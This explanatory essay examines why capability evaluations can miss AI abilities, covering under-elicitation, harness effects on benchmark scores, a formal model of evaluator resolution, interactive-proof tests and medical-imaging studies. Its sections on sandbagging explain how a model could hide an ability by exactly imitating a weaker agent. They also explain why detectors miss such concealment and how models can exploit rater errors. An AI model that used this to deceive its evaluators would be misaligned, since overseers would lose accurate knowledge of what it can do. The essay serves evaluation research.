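# Blind spots in capability evaluation: why evaluators may miss abilities they cannot represent

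## What a capability evaluation does, and what it can fail to see

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Someone gives the model tasks, judges the replies and draws a conclusion about an ability, such as whether the model can exploit flaws in software. Developers use these tests to compare models and to decide what safeguards a new one needs, and outside auditors use them to check developers' claims. Capability here means whatever a model can do under some prompt, set of tools and amount of effort, whether or not it does so in a given test. The examinee is the model under test. The evaluator, which has limits of its own, consists of the people, tasks, answer keys, graders and records used to test it.

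David Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* illustrates this limit with chess. It imagines someone in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs such as Mac Hack VI, which wins some tournaments but cannot compete with grandmasters. An obvious method is to have grandmasters grade whether a program finds the best move, or at least avoids a blunder. Manheim thinks this would have worked for decades, with rankings that roughly matched the programs' real strength. It would have stopped working in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters choose are not always the ones that win. A decade later every engine was stronger than the best human, so a grandmaster could give a move a low mark either because it was bad or because it was too good for the grandmaster to understand.

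This is a thought experiment. In reality, programs play one another, and the results determine their ranking. Those games also showed how far ahead the programs were, which grandmasters could not necessarily have found out by playing. According to Manheim, the best programs were not wildly better than the best humans for about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue, but they are today. The method works because it doesn't take an expert to determine who won a finished game of chess. Manheim worries about fields such as medical treatment, which have no contest of that kind and where answers are usually judged against what a human expert would have said.

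### From task to verdict

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, divides an evaluation into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing the results. Dividing it into five steps makes it easier to find where information gets lost.

Evaluators cannot measure "mathematical reasoning" directly, so they choose problems to stand in for it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a developer who wants to know how many backdoors (hidden ways into a system) a model might insert into company code during a deployment. The researchers write artificial programming problems and have the model try to plant backdoors there, with monitoring in place. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation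 of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, warns that automatic grading favours abilities a machine can easily score over the ability evaluators want to measure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks that experts could pass themselves and on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This weeds out ambiguous questions, but it also limits the test to what experts can already do.

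The next step is elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort that evaluators use to get a model to show what it can do. Much of this is trial and error, in which evaluators reword an instruction, let the model reason for longer, and run the tasks again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to experiment on one set of items and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Otherwise, evaluators may end up with a prompt that fits those particular questions and a score that overstates the ability.

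Scoring determines what counts as success and how successes are combined. It involves a scale and a reference answer, which the test treats as correct but which may be wrong. Suppose a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and gets three attempts. Its chance of passing is about 98% (1 − 0.25³) if one success is enough, but about 42% (0.75³) if all three attempts must succeed. Anthropic suggests the lenient rule for tools where one success is enough and the strict rule for products whose users expect the same quality every time. Once several strong models reach the top of the scale, the test can no longer distinguish between them.

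The grader then decides whether a reply is acceptable, or which of two replies is better. It can be a program, a person or another language model. Programs are cheap and consistent, but they reject valid answers that depart from the expected pattern. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution. Language models handle free-form replies better, but they also make mistakes, so evaluators are usually advised to check a sample of their grades against human judgements. A person's judgement is therefore the final check on open-ended work, and if a model grader detects a real difference that the person misses, the disagreement counts against the grader.

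The last step is interpretation, in which evaluators turn results into a claim about the world. In Redwood Research's example, they use results on backdoors in artificial problems to make an estimate for real company code. Interpretation is also where a score of 5% becomes a claim that the model cannot do the task, yet the International Network's guidance does not cover this step.

### Why a failed test proves little

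Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show that a model can do at least so much (a lower bound), but not that it can do no more (an upper bound). If a model finds a certain kind of security flaw, evaluators know it can find that kind of flaw. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with a better prompt, further training or better tools, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have got the best out of it. This problem is usually called under-elicitation.

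Their main example involves an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, the model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave it new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and information. With this scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

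More recent work mostly treats this point as settled. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) urges providers to publish capability results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits those conditions is only a claim about one testing configuration.

Redwood Research instead defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound, for particular models in a particular deployment, and then works out which assumptions would make that bound hold. Where the danger is human misuse, the testers must be more capable than the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more capable than the lone terrorists who might use a model, but it is not more capable than everyone who works on open-source AI. The disagreement with Barnett and Thiergart is smaller than it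 looks, since they also allow that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they reliably outperformed attackers. On either view, a model's failure on a test is not enough by itself to establish an upper bound.

The size of the gap can still surprise professional evaluators. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games. Players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and humans can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for OpenAI's new model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The games were the same, but the scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the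 model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

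OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism five weeks earlier for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

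The higher score could be credited to the model alone or to the model plus a memory aid. In remarks published in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any user of the developer's interface can switch on. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately. By the definition of capability given above, the 99.9% counts because Astra can achieve it with some set of tools. The 62.7% was a valid lower bound, but it was far below what the model could do.

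Comparisons between models need more care. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison without mentioning the harness. Both scores were sound, but the mistake was in how they were interpreted.

### When the limit lies in the evaluator

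Astra's success was easy to recognise because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The score rose as soon as the harness let the model perform better, so the only difficulty was getting the model to show its ability. Manheim's grandmasters have difficulty judging the play itself. Even if a program played at full strength on every move, with all the time and hardware it could use, they would be unable to tell a brilliant move from an odd one.

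*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) separates under-elicitation, which concerns the examinee, from its own subject, the evaluator's resolution. Resolution is the set of differences an evaluator can register. Mahran formally models an evaluator as a division of inputs into classes whose members it cannot tell apart, however much they actually differ. Harder questions and richer scaffolding put pressure on the examinee but do not improve the evaluator's resolution. When a model passes a test, the result looks the same whether the evaluator was adequate or too coarse for the task.

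In practice the two problems are linked, because a coarse evaluator can cause under-elicitation. One way to elicit an ability is to train the model towards it, with human ratings as the reward. Redwood Research argues that if the raters cannot recognise competent behaviour, there is no reason to expect the training to bring it out, and the model may learn to exploit the raters' errors instead. More training against the same ratings will not fix the under-elicitation.

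Saying that an evaluator "cannot represent" an ability can mean two things. The first is that the evaluator cannot tell two cases apart. Manheim describes a model that detects cancer on a scan where no human can see it. The doctors who label the data think the scan is healthy, so they count the model's answer as a false alarm, and the model scores worse than a human because it detects cancer that humans miss. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, someone could correct the record, though Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would bother. The doctors have the concept of cancer and have asked the right question, but they can't see the cancer on the scan.

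It can also mean that the evaluator lacks the concept altogether, so nobody writes the test. This is unawareness, which means not knowing something and also not knowing that one does not know it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluations depend on somebody knowing which capabilities to look for. They suggest that a language model with genomic data in its training might spot biological threats that people have missed. Evaluators would then have no score for that ability, rather than a wrong one. Better eyesight would fix the cancer labels, but it would not help anyone think of the missing test. Fine-tuning offers little help either, since it needs examples, and nobody has examples of a type of vulnerability that nobody has discovered.

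These cases might support either the strong thesis that an evaluator cannot detect abilities beyond its own, or the weak thesis that it misses some of them and gets no warning when it does.

Chess poses a difficulty for the strong thesis because programs are ranked by their results against each other. A tournament organiser who would lose to every program can still see from the results table which one is strongest. Tests with recorded answers raise a similar difficulty. A defender might reply that the evaluator's "own" abilities should include those of the whole apparatus, including the rival programs. But the winner is stronger than everything else in that apparatus, and the table still shows it.

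The weak thesis is harder to refute but easier to make trivial, since every instrument misses something. Its substantive claim is that an evaluation can miss an ability without warning. When every strong model scores 100% on a benchmark, anyone can see that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. But when a model spots the invisible tumour, its correct answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Both theses need testing, starting with the formal argument that an evaluator can certify no more than it can tell apart.

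## A formal model of what an evaluator can certify

The formal argument comes from Mahran's single-author preprint, which appeared on 23 October 2026 and is still in its first version. Most of its proofs take only a few lines, but it is harder to determine which real evaluations they apply to.

An agent in this model perceives an input s as a percept P(s), then turns that percept into a reply E(P(s)). The key axiom is that the input affects the reply only through the percept, so the agent must give the same reply to any two inputs that produce the same percept. Randomness counts as part of the input, like the seed of a random number generator, so the same input always gets the same reply.

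Inputs that an agent cannot tell apart form a cell, and the agent's cells together form its partition. One partition refines another when each of its cells fits inside a single cell of the other, so the first agent can make every distinction the second can. Often neither partition refines the other. A colour-blind botanist may confuse red berries with green ones but distinguish two species that a visitor with normal sight cannot tell apart. Mahran expects this to be usual when agents differ in design.

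A test consists of inputs and, for each input, a set of acceptable replies. An evaluator can grade the test only if any two inputs that look the same to the evaluator have the same acceptable replies. A judge who reads only final answers could not grade a test in which the right reply depends on whether the reasoning was sound, because two inputs with the same final answer could have different acceptable replies.

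### What an examinee can hide

Suppose the examinee B has a partition that refines the evaluator A's, meaning that each of B's cells lies inside one of A's. B can then work out what A perceives by ignoring the distinctions A does not make. If a(s) and b(s) are A's and B's percepts of an input s, there is a function h such that a(s) = h(b(s)). B can therefore copy any agent that perceives only what A perceives, by converting its own percept into A's and giving that agent's reply. B can also pass any test A can grade, as long as every question has at least one acceptable reply. All the inputs in one of A's cells share the same acceptable replies, so B can choose one and give it for every input in that cell.

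Suppose B cannot tell two inputs apart, and no reply is acceptable for both. B gives the same reply to both inputs, so it must fail on at least one. A will catch the failure if it tries both inputs and grades the replies by the test's rule. This holds even for tests that A could not grade from its own perception, although A must then get the verdicts from another source.

B can therefore hide its ability to make distinctions that A misses, but not its failure to tell apart a pair of inputs that A distinguishes. One such pair is enough for A to detect the failure, however many distinctions B makes that A misses.

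### The echo test

Mahran turns this into a single test, in which A shows B an input and accepts any reply that A perceives as identical to that input. The idea grew out of a dialogue in *Perception Lie Paradox* (Mahran, 2012). One agent says "Hello". Another hears the sound, understands something by it and repeats it. The speaker recognises its own "Hello" and concludes, perhaps wrongly, that both understood the same thing. Similarly, if one person sees tomatoes as red and another sees them as what the first would call blue, they can agree about tomatoes indefinitely, because each interprets the other's colour words using the colours they see themselves.

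The 2012 paper then describes a hypothetical judge who can look directly at both agents' percepts. Any difference the judge sees is real, but if the judge sees none, the percepts either match or differ too finely for the judge to detect. The judge can therefore be certain that two agents perceive differently, but never that they perceive alike.

In the echo test, inputs from different cells of A's partition have no acceptable reply in common. B can therefore pass on every input if and only if its partition refines A's, assuming that each of A's cells contains something B can say. Mahran also proves that no other test A can grade requires B to have a finer partition than the echo test does, so A learns nothing more about B's partition if B passes a harder test.

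If B passes on every possible input, A knows that B separates everything A separates. This sets a lower bound on what B can separate but no upper bound, because an agent equal to A and one that makes far more distinctions can both pass with identical replies. A can learn about B's partition from a failure only if B is cooperative, meaning that B knows what A can tell apart and passes whenever its own partition allows. A then knows that B confuses some pair of inputs, but B may still make finer distinctions than A everywhere else.

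### Twenty worked solutions

In the paper's example, each input is a worked solution to a problem. Its reasoning is either valid or flawed, and its final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. The evaluator A is a judge whose rubric covers only the final answer. A's partition therefore has ten cells, each with one valid and one flawed solution that share an answer. A longer rubric would not help A tell the two apart if it still covered only the answer. To pass A's echo test, an examinee must reply with a solution that has the same final answer as the one it was shown.

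The example has four examinees. B reads both the reasoning and the answer. It replies with the valid solution when shown either of the solutions that end in 5, and it does the same for every other digit. It passes all twenty times. B′ reads only the final answer and gives exactly the same replies as B. Only B can tell the flawed solutions from the valid ones, but A observes no difference between the two examinees.

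D reads only the final answer and mistakes every 8 for a 3. It therefore gives the same reply to a valid solution ending in 3 and a valid solution ending in 8, so it fails on one of them. D′ also mistakes every 8 for a 3, but it reads the reasoning as well. It fails in the same way as D, so A cannot tell from this failure whether D′ can follow an argument.

A second observer, O, reads only the reasoning and can sort the solutions into two groups, valid and flawed, so it is much coarser than A. But together A and O can tell all twenty solutions apart. Mahran calls such a combination the join of the two partitions. The join separates two inputs whenever at least one of the observers does. To pass the echo test for A and O together, an examinee must return exactly the solution it was shown.

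The most solutions each examinee could pass are as follows.

| Examinee | What it reads | Cells in its partition | Best score, A alone | Best score, A and O together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | reasoning and answer | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B′ | answer only | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| D | answer only, 8 mistaken for 3 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| D′ | reasoning and answer, 8 mistaken for 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

With A alone, D′ scores lower than B′, even though D′ can follow the reasoning and B′ can't. Adding O reverses their order. It also separates D from D′, which are indistinguishable with A alone.

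An added observer helps a group tell more inputs apart only if it separates a pair the group has so far confused. More judges with A's rubric would add nothing, and neither would judges who noted whether the answer was odd or even. Several noisy judges can still be useful because averaging their votes cancels some of their errors, but the model leaves this out.

Whether the group benefits also depends on how it combines its verdicts. If an examinee passes when either observer accepts its reply, B′ scores 20 again, because A accepts everything it says. Its score falls to 10 only if both observers must accept. The join describes what A and O could tell apart if they pooled everything they saw, but a badly chosen voting rule can lose those distinctions.

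### Honest weakness looks like concealment

Suppose B tries to hide that it reads the reasoning. An evaluator worried about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, might treat failures on the echo test as a warning sign. If A is the evaluator and uses this method, it flags D and D′, which are hiding nothing, and clears B.

Mahran proves this in general for an evaluator that tries every input. The method flags every examinee that honestly misses one of the evaluator's distinctions, but never flags a concealer that behaves exactly like the evaluator's equal. For these two groups it does worse than chance. Less careful concealers will misjudge what the evaluator can see and sometimes be caught, so a detector tested only on concealers may look fairly good. Mahran proposes adding honestly weak models to the trial, matched to the concealers' performance, and counting how often the detector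 flags the weak models.

If B cooperates, adding O lets it prove that it reads the reasoning, which it couldn't prove to A alone. But if B keeps replying with the valid solution whatever it sees, it scores 10, as B′ does. The stronger evaluator still can't tell an examinee that won't show the ability from one that doesn't have it.

B could also imitate D by answering 3 whenever it sees an 8. A would then wrongly conclude that B confuses the two digits. B can imitate any agent whose partition it refines, and if it reproduces that agent's replies exactly, no evaluator that sees only the replies can tell them apart. This holds even if the evaluator draws finer distinctions, adapts its questions, or asks them over many rounds.

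If B imitates another agent imperfectly, their replies will differ on some inputs. An evaluator that tries one of those inputs and can perceive the difference learns that B is not the agent it was imitating. This does not show that B is hiding anything because, as Mahran points out, any pattern of replies could also come from an agent that conceals nothing. Evaluators can treat a strange set of mistakes as evidence of concealment only if they have some idea of the mistakes that honest weak models make.

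Asking B about its abilities doesn't solve the problem, because B's answer is just another reply. A probe that reads B's internal activations can show that B draws a distinction, but the probe may itself merge two states that differ, so failing to find a distinction is only weak evidence that B doesn't draw one. Evaluators can also fine-tune a model or add noise to its weights, which sometimes exposes sandbagging. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the altered system is a different agent in the formal model.

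### How far the model fits real evaluations

The theorems concern discrimination, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. If two questions have no correct answer in common, an examinee that can't tell them apart will get at least one of them wrong. Being able to tell them apart doesn't mean it can answer either. A simple text-matching program can distinguish "Is 2⁵⁹ − 1 prime?" from "Is 2⁶¹ − 1 prime?", but it can't work out that only the second number is prime.

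Copying is a more serious problem. Mahran counts copying and retrieval as forms of perception, so a program that returns its input unchanged passes every echo test without being competent at anything. On this reading, a system that can copy its prompt has the finest possible partition of prompts, and any error it makes is a failure of competence. This limitation, which the paper acknowledges, removes much of the value of the lower bound. Current chat models can repeat a short prompt, so evaluators learn very little from a pass on the echo test for short text inputs. The result about imitation is less affected because it requires only that the examinee draw the necessary distinctions, which a system that can copy its prompt already does.

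The same difficulty arises with the evaluator. The grandmasters in Manheim's thought experiment can tell any two chess moves apart, even when they can't judge which is better. If their partition includes every distinction they can act on, they are already as sharp as possible, and the theory doesn't explain why they would misjudge a move. To apply the theory to them, one has to define their percept more narrowly, as whatever they take into account when they give a mark. The paper treats the judge who reads only final answers this way, which is legitimate because the proofs hold for any definition of the percept. But the grandmasters' resolution then depends on how much chess they know, and the principle that perception limits judgement means only that a verdict can't depend on anything the judge doesn't take into account.

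Perception is also a matter of degree, whereas the model's partitions are exact. The paper does cover examinees that reply at random. Suppose D tosses a coin to choose between answering 3 and 8 whenever it sees either digit. It gets both members of a confused pair right with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. No other strategy does better, because if D answers one input correctly with probability p, it can answer the other correctly with probability at most 1 − p, and p(1 − p) is never more than ¼. If the evaluator tries each input m times, the chance that D gets every answer right is at most 4⁻ᵐ, which is below one in a thousand when m is 5. Unreliable perception is harder to handle. For example, a grader may notice a flawed step seven times out of ten, and Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to such cases.

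The lower bound also depends on trying every input. Even with only twenty solutions, if D always answers 3 when unsure and A tries ten solutions at random, A misses both of the solutions ending in 8 about 24% of the time, and D gets a perfect score. Real tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the paper doesn't estimate how many inputs A would need to try to find a confused pair.

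*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) gives a related result on when a sample is enough. It considers an evaluator who wants to estimate a model's average score but sees only its outputs on a set of test items, and can't rule out that the model trained on those items. Accurate estimates are possible only if a small number of distinct inputs account for most of the inputs that matter. Words can meet this condition. In a collection of Reddit text with 4.2 billion words, 10,000 of the 3.46 million distinct words account for nearly 93% of the total, so a moderate number of words may be enough to evaluate a text-to-speech system. In some cases, the evaluator can also get better estimates by querying the model on fresh inputs.

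Averages are less useful for a dangerous ability that appears only on rare inputs. The 100,000 most common words in the Reddit collection cover nearly 99% of the text but leave out more than three million distinct words. *Conflux* (2026), a paper on preventing AI systems from gaining unauthorised privileges, states that no finite number of observations can establish that a security defence will always hold, unless the evaluator assumes something about how the defence will behave in future. This is because a safe defence and an unsafe one can behave identically in every interaction the evaluator has seen.

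Finally, the theorem does not guarantee that the examinee, B, can produce a perfect imitation, even if one exists. To imitate a particular weaker model, B has to know how that model behaves and compute what it would say each time, including its mistakes. Some imitations are easy, however. A model that claims ignorance whenever someone asks about viruses behaves exactly like an otherwise identical model that really is ignorant and admits it. Evaluators might find the gap suspicious if the model did well in the rest of biology, but it could also have an innocent explanation, such as the developer having removed virology from the training data. How hard it is to hide an ability therefore depends on how much evaluators know about how honest models behave.

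The bounds in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) concern models constructed as worst cases, whose behaviour depends on a hidden context that the evaluator can't observe, and one of the paper's results relies on unproven cryptographic assumptions. The paper acknowledges that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Mahran's theorems likewise establish that concealment can escape detection, without estimating how often it does. The preprint derives some predictions about detection and weight noise but does not test them.

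### Blackwell's ordering of experiments

The idea that a sharper observer can reproduce what a coarser one sees, but not the reverse, is much older. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, studied how to compare experiments, meaning sources of information about an unknown state of the world. In the modern statement, which *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) reviews, one source is at least as informative as another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with it, whatever they had to decide. This is true exactly when someone could produce the second source's signals by adding noise to the first's.

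Mahran acknowledges that the model draws on Blackwell's theorem. The function h, which discards the distinctions A doesn't draw, corresponds to the noise in that theorem. The preprint adds an examinee that chooses its replies and may have reasons to choose misleading ones. Blackwell's version handles noisy signals from the start, so it may be a better basis for a theory of graders who notice some flaws and miss others.

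For two observers, the two approaches are closely connected. *Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022) shows that whenever one experiment is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense, some pair of signals produces the same two experiments, with the better signal refining the worse one. The paper also shows that this can fail for larger collections of experiments. So even if noisy graders can be ranked two at a time, there may be no single set of signals in which each better grader's signal refines each worse one's.

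The best grader to use alone may not be the best one to add to a panel. In the example of the twenty solutions, a second copy of A has ten cells but adds nothing, while O has only two cells but doubles the number of solutions the group can tell apart. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, work out when one signal is more valuable than another whatever else the decision-maker can observe. Every result the better signal can give must either reveal the true state or refine the result of the worse one. Few pairs of real graders are likely to meet that condition, so evaluators usually have to ask what a new grader would catch that the current ones miss.

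### The regress of evaluators

An evaluator is an agent with its own partition. Mahran argues that certifying that A draws the right distinctions would require an evaluator with a finer partition than A's, and certifying that evaluator would require one with a still finer partition. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the chain must stop at a partition that separates every input, but no agent in the chain can establish that it has reached the end. On this view, an outside standard would not solve the problem, because it would itself be some agent's partition.

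This is a good argument against anyone who claims that their evaluator misses nothing. Most evaluators need only some assurance that the grader can separate the cases that matter for a particular test. One way to check is to break a step in a valid solution and see whether the grader's mark changes. The person who broke the step knows that the two versions differ because they made the change, so they don't need sharper perception than the grader's. The model counts that person's memory as part of their perception, so they are still the sharper agent. The formal claim still holds, but it is much less of a limitation if an evaluator can become sharper by keeping a record of what it changed.

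In this model, A can also discover that B sees something A does not. Suppose B answers correctly when the reasoning is valid and replies with 0 when it is flawed. A shows B two solutions that end in 5 and look the same to A, and B replies with 5 to one and 0 to the other. If A knows that B's replies aren't random, it can conclude that the two solutions differ in some way. But on the echo test, A has to mark the 0 as a failure. Any such demonstration of B's extra ability must include an answer that A counts as wrong, because two replies that look different to A can't both match inputs that look the same to A.

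A would still not know whether the solutions that got a 0 were the flawed ones. Mahran sees this as a reason why an agent can't verify the adequacy of a supervisor sharper than itself. That conclusion depends on A having to judge this from its own percepts of the solutions. The chess organiser avoids the problem with just three cells: win, loss and draw.

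## How an evaluator can detect an ability it lacks

A colour-blind examiner has two balls that look identical to him. A friend says that one is red and the other green. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or leaves them alone, depending on a coin he tossed in private. Then he shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them.

If she can see the difference, she answers correctly every time. If the balls look the same to her, she can only guess, and her chance of getting n answers right in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds. After 20 correct answers, the examiner has excellent evidence that she can tell the balls apart, even though he still can't.

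She doesn't have to be perfect. Someone guessing would get at least 18 out of 20 right only about once in 5,000 attempts, so a friend with slightly unreliable eyes would still convince him. Unreliable perception is awkward to represent with the exact partitions in Mahran's model, but ordinary statistics can handle it here.

The test doesn't show that she relies on colour. One ball may have a scratch, or the examiner may pull a face after a swap. He would have to rule out such clues separately, for instance by using new balls and asking someone who doesn't know about the coin toss to hold them up.

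### Shuffled graphs

In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a mathematical version of this test in which scratches can't matter. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Anyone who knows the right relabelling can prove this by writing it down for others to check. Proving that no relabelling works is harder. Two graphs with 20 points each have about 2.4 billion billion possible relabellings. There are much better methods than trying them all, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every pair of large graphs.

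The protocol has a verifier with limited computing power and a prover with as much as it needs. Both can see the two graphs, G₀ and G₁. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁.
2. It relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two graphs H came from.
4. The verifier compares this answer with its record of the coin toss.

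If the graphs are not isomorphic, H matches only one of them, and the prover can work out which, so it is right every time. If they are isomorphic, H is equally likely to have come from G₀ or G₁, so even an infinitely powerful prover is right only half the time. Twenty correct answers in a row are therefore strong evidence that the graphs are not isomorphic, because if they were, the prover would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly every time.

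The verifier knows where H came from only because it did the shuffling, and without its record it might have no practical way to tell. The record must stay secret, because a prover that saw the coin toss would pass even if the graphs were isomorphic. The random relabelling also removes any incidental clue, such as the order of the points, and leaves only the structure of the graph. The colour-blind examiner has no similar way to remove everything about the balls except their colour.

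### Where the record belongs

Both tests seem to refute the strong thesis that an evaluator cannot detect abilities beyond its own. Mahran's theorems still hold if the examiner's memory counts as part of his perception, as it did for the person who broke a step in a solution and remembered doing so. A swap and a non-swap look the same to the examiner, but he remembers whether he swapped, so the two fall in different cells and he can grade the test. This is an inference from the preprint's definitions, not one of its results, but Mahran treats reference answers similarly. A judge who has the reference answers can grade a benchmark if the judge can tell apart any two items whose answers differ.

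With his memory, the examiner can distinguish more than he can by eyesight alone, but only among balls he has handled himself. If someone produces a third ball, the friend can match it to one of the first two and he can't. She has a general ability that he lacks, and he detected it using a few facts he had arranged to know.

The strong thesis is false if the evaluator's "own" abilities are what it can see or do unaided. If they include every fact in its notes, the thesis may be true, but it no longer implies that evaluators can't detect abilities they lack.

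The examiner has to create his own record. In medicine, someone has often written down the answer already, for another reason.

### Race in X-rays

Between 2017 and 2022, two studies used such records to show that neural networks could detect information in medical images that doctors apparently could not. In the later study, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Their three chest X-ray collections covered about 209,000 patients and 680,000 images. Because the labels came from the patients, no radiologist had to identify race from an X-ray. The researchers tested each network on patients it had not seen, and then on the other collections.

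They measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, 0.87–0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

The researchers then tried to explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Performance changed little when they clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, or when they blanked out any one of nine squares of the image. After a filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the network still predicted race well. Disease may play some part, since the AUC was 0.75 after training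 on data with an equal distribution of diseases. The team could not isolate any feature that explained the accuracy.

The evidence that radiologists can't do this is weaker. Gichoya and colleagues cite a widely held belief among radiologists that it is almost impossible, but their main text reports no test of it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a chest X-ray model with radiologists and finds that the model encodes significantly more demographic information, such as race, than they do.

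Later work has explained part of what the networks use. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that Burns and colleagues showed a network can identify race from only a count of how many pixels have each shade. Sutariya and Petersen also credit Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) with finding that technical settings, including the position from which staff take the image, contribute a great deal.

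The networks may partly be detecting the settings a hospital uses to X-ray different patients, rather than anything about their bodies. Gichoya and colleagues partly addressed this worry by showing that networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital location still did well. But the worry is reasonable. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but their predictions of race were worse, did not transfer well between institutions, and seemed to depend on known confounders. Checking predictions against the X-ray labels shows that the networks can predict self-reported race from the image, but not how they do it.

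Labels can also reveal information in a network that was trained for another purpose. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to find disease, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen did something similar with a more carefully prepared disease model, using only frontal views, keeping one image per patient, and rotating and flipping the training images to vary them. They got only 0.64, and 0.62 on images from another source. They point out that a network that could use race to diagnose disease doesn't necessarily do so.

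### Sex in retinal photographs

In the earlier study, which came from Google, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017; journal version 2018). They tested the networks on 12,026 further patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, a US screening service for diabetic eye disease. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.97 in both groups. In the British group, the networks' age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age.

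To find out which parts of the images the networks relied on, the team produced heat maps. Ophthalmologists examined 100 images without knowing which prediction each map belonged to, and found that the maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This evidence is indirect, because the maps came from smaller, less powerful networks than the ones that produced the best scores.

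Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, asked 26 ophthalmologists to judge sex from retinal images. They did no better than chance, or than 31 non-experts. Labels had shown that the images contain information about sex, and the doctors learned to see some of it when the researchers trained them to recognise features found with the help of a network. Their performance improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. The group's preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, reports that men tend to have a darker area around the optic disc and more branches in their blood vessels, though these differences are small.

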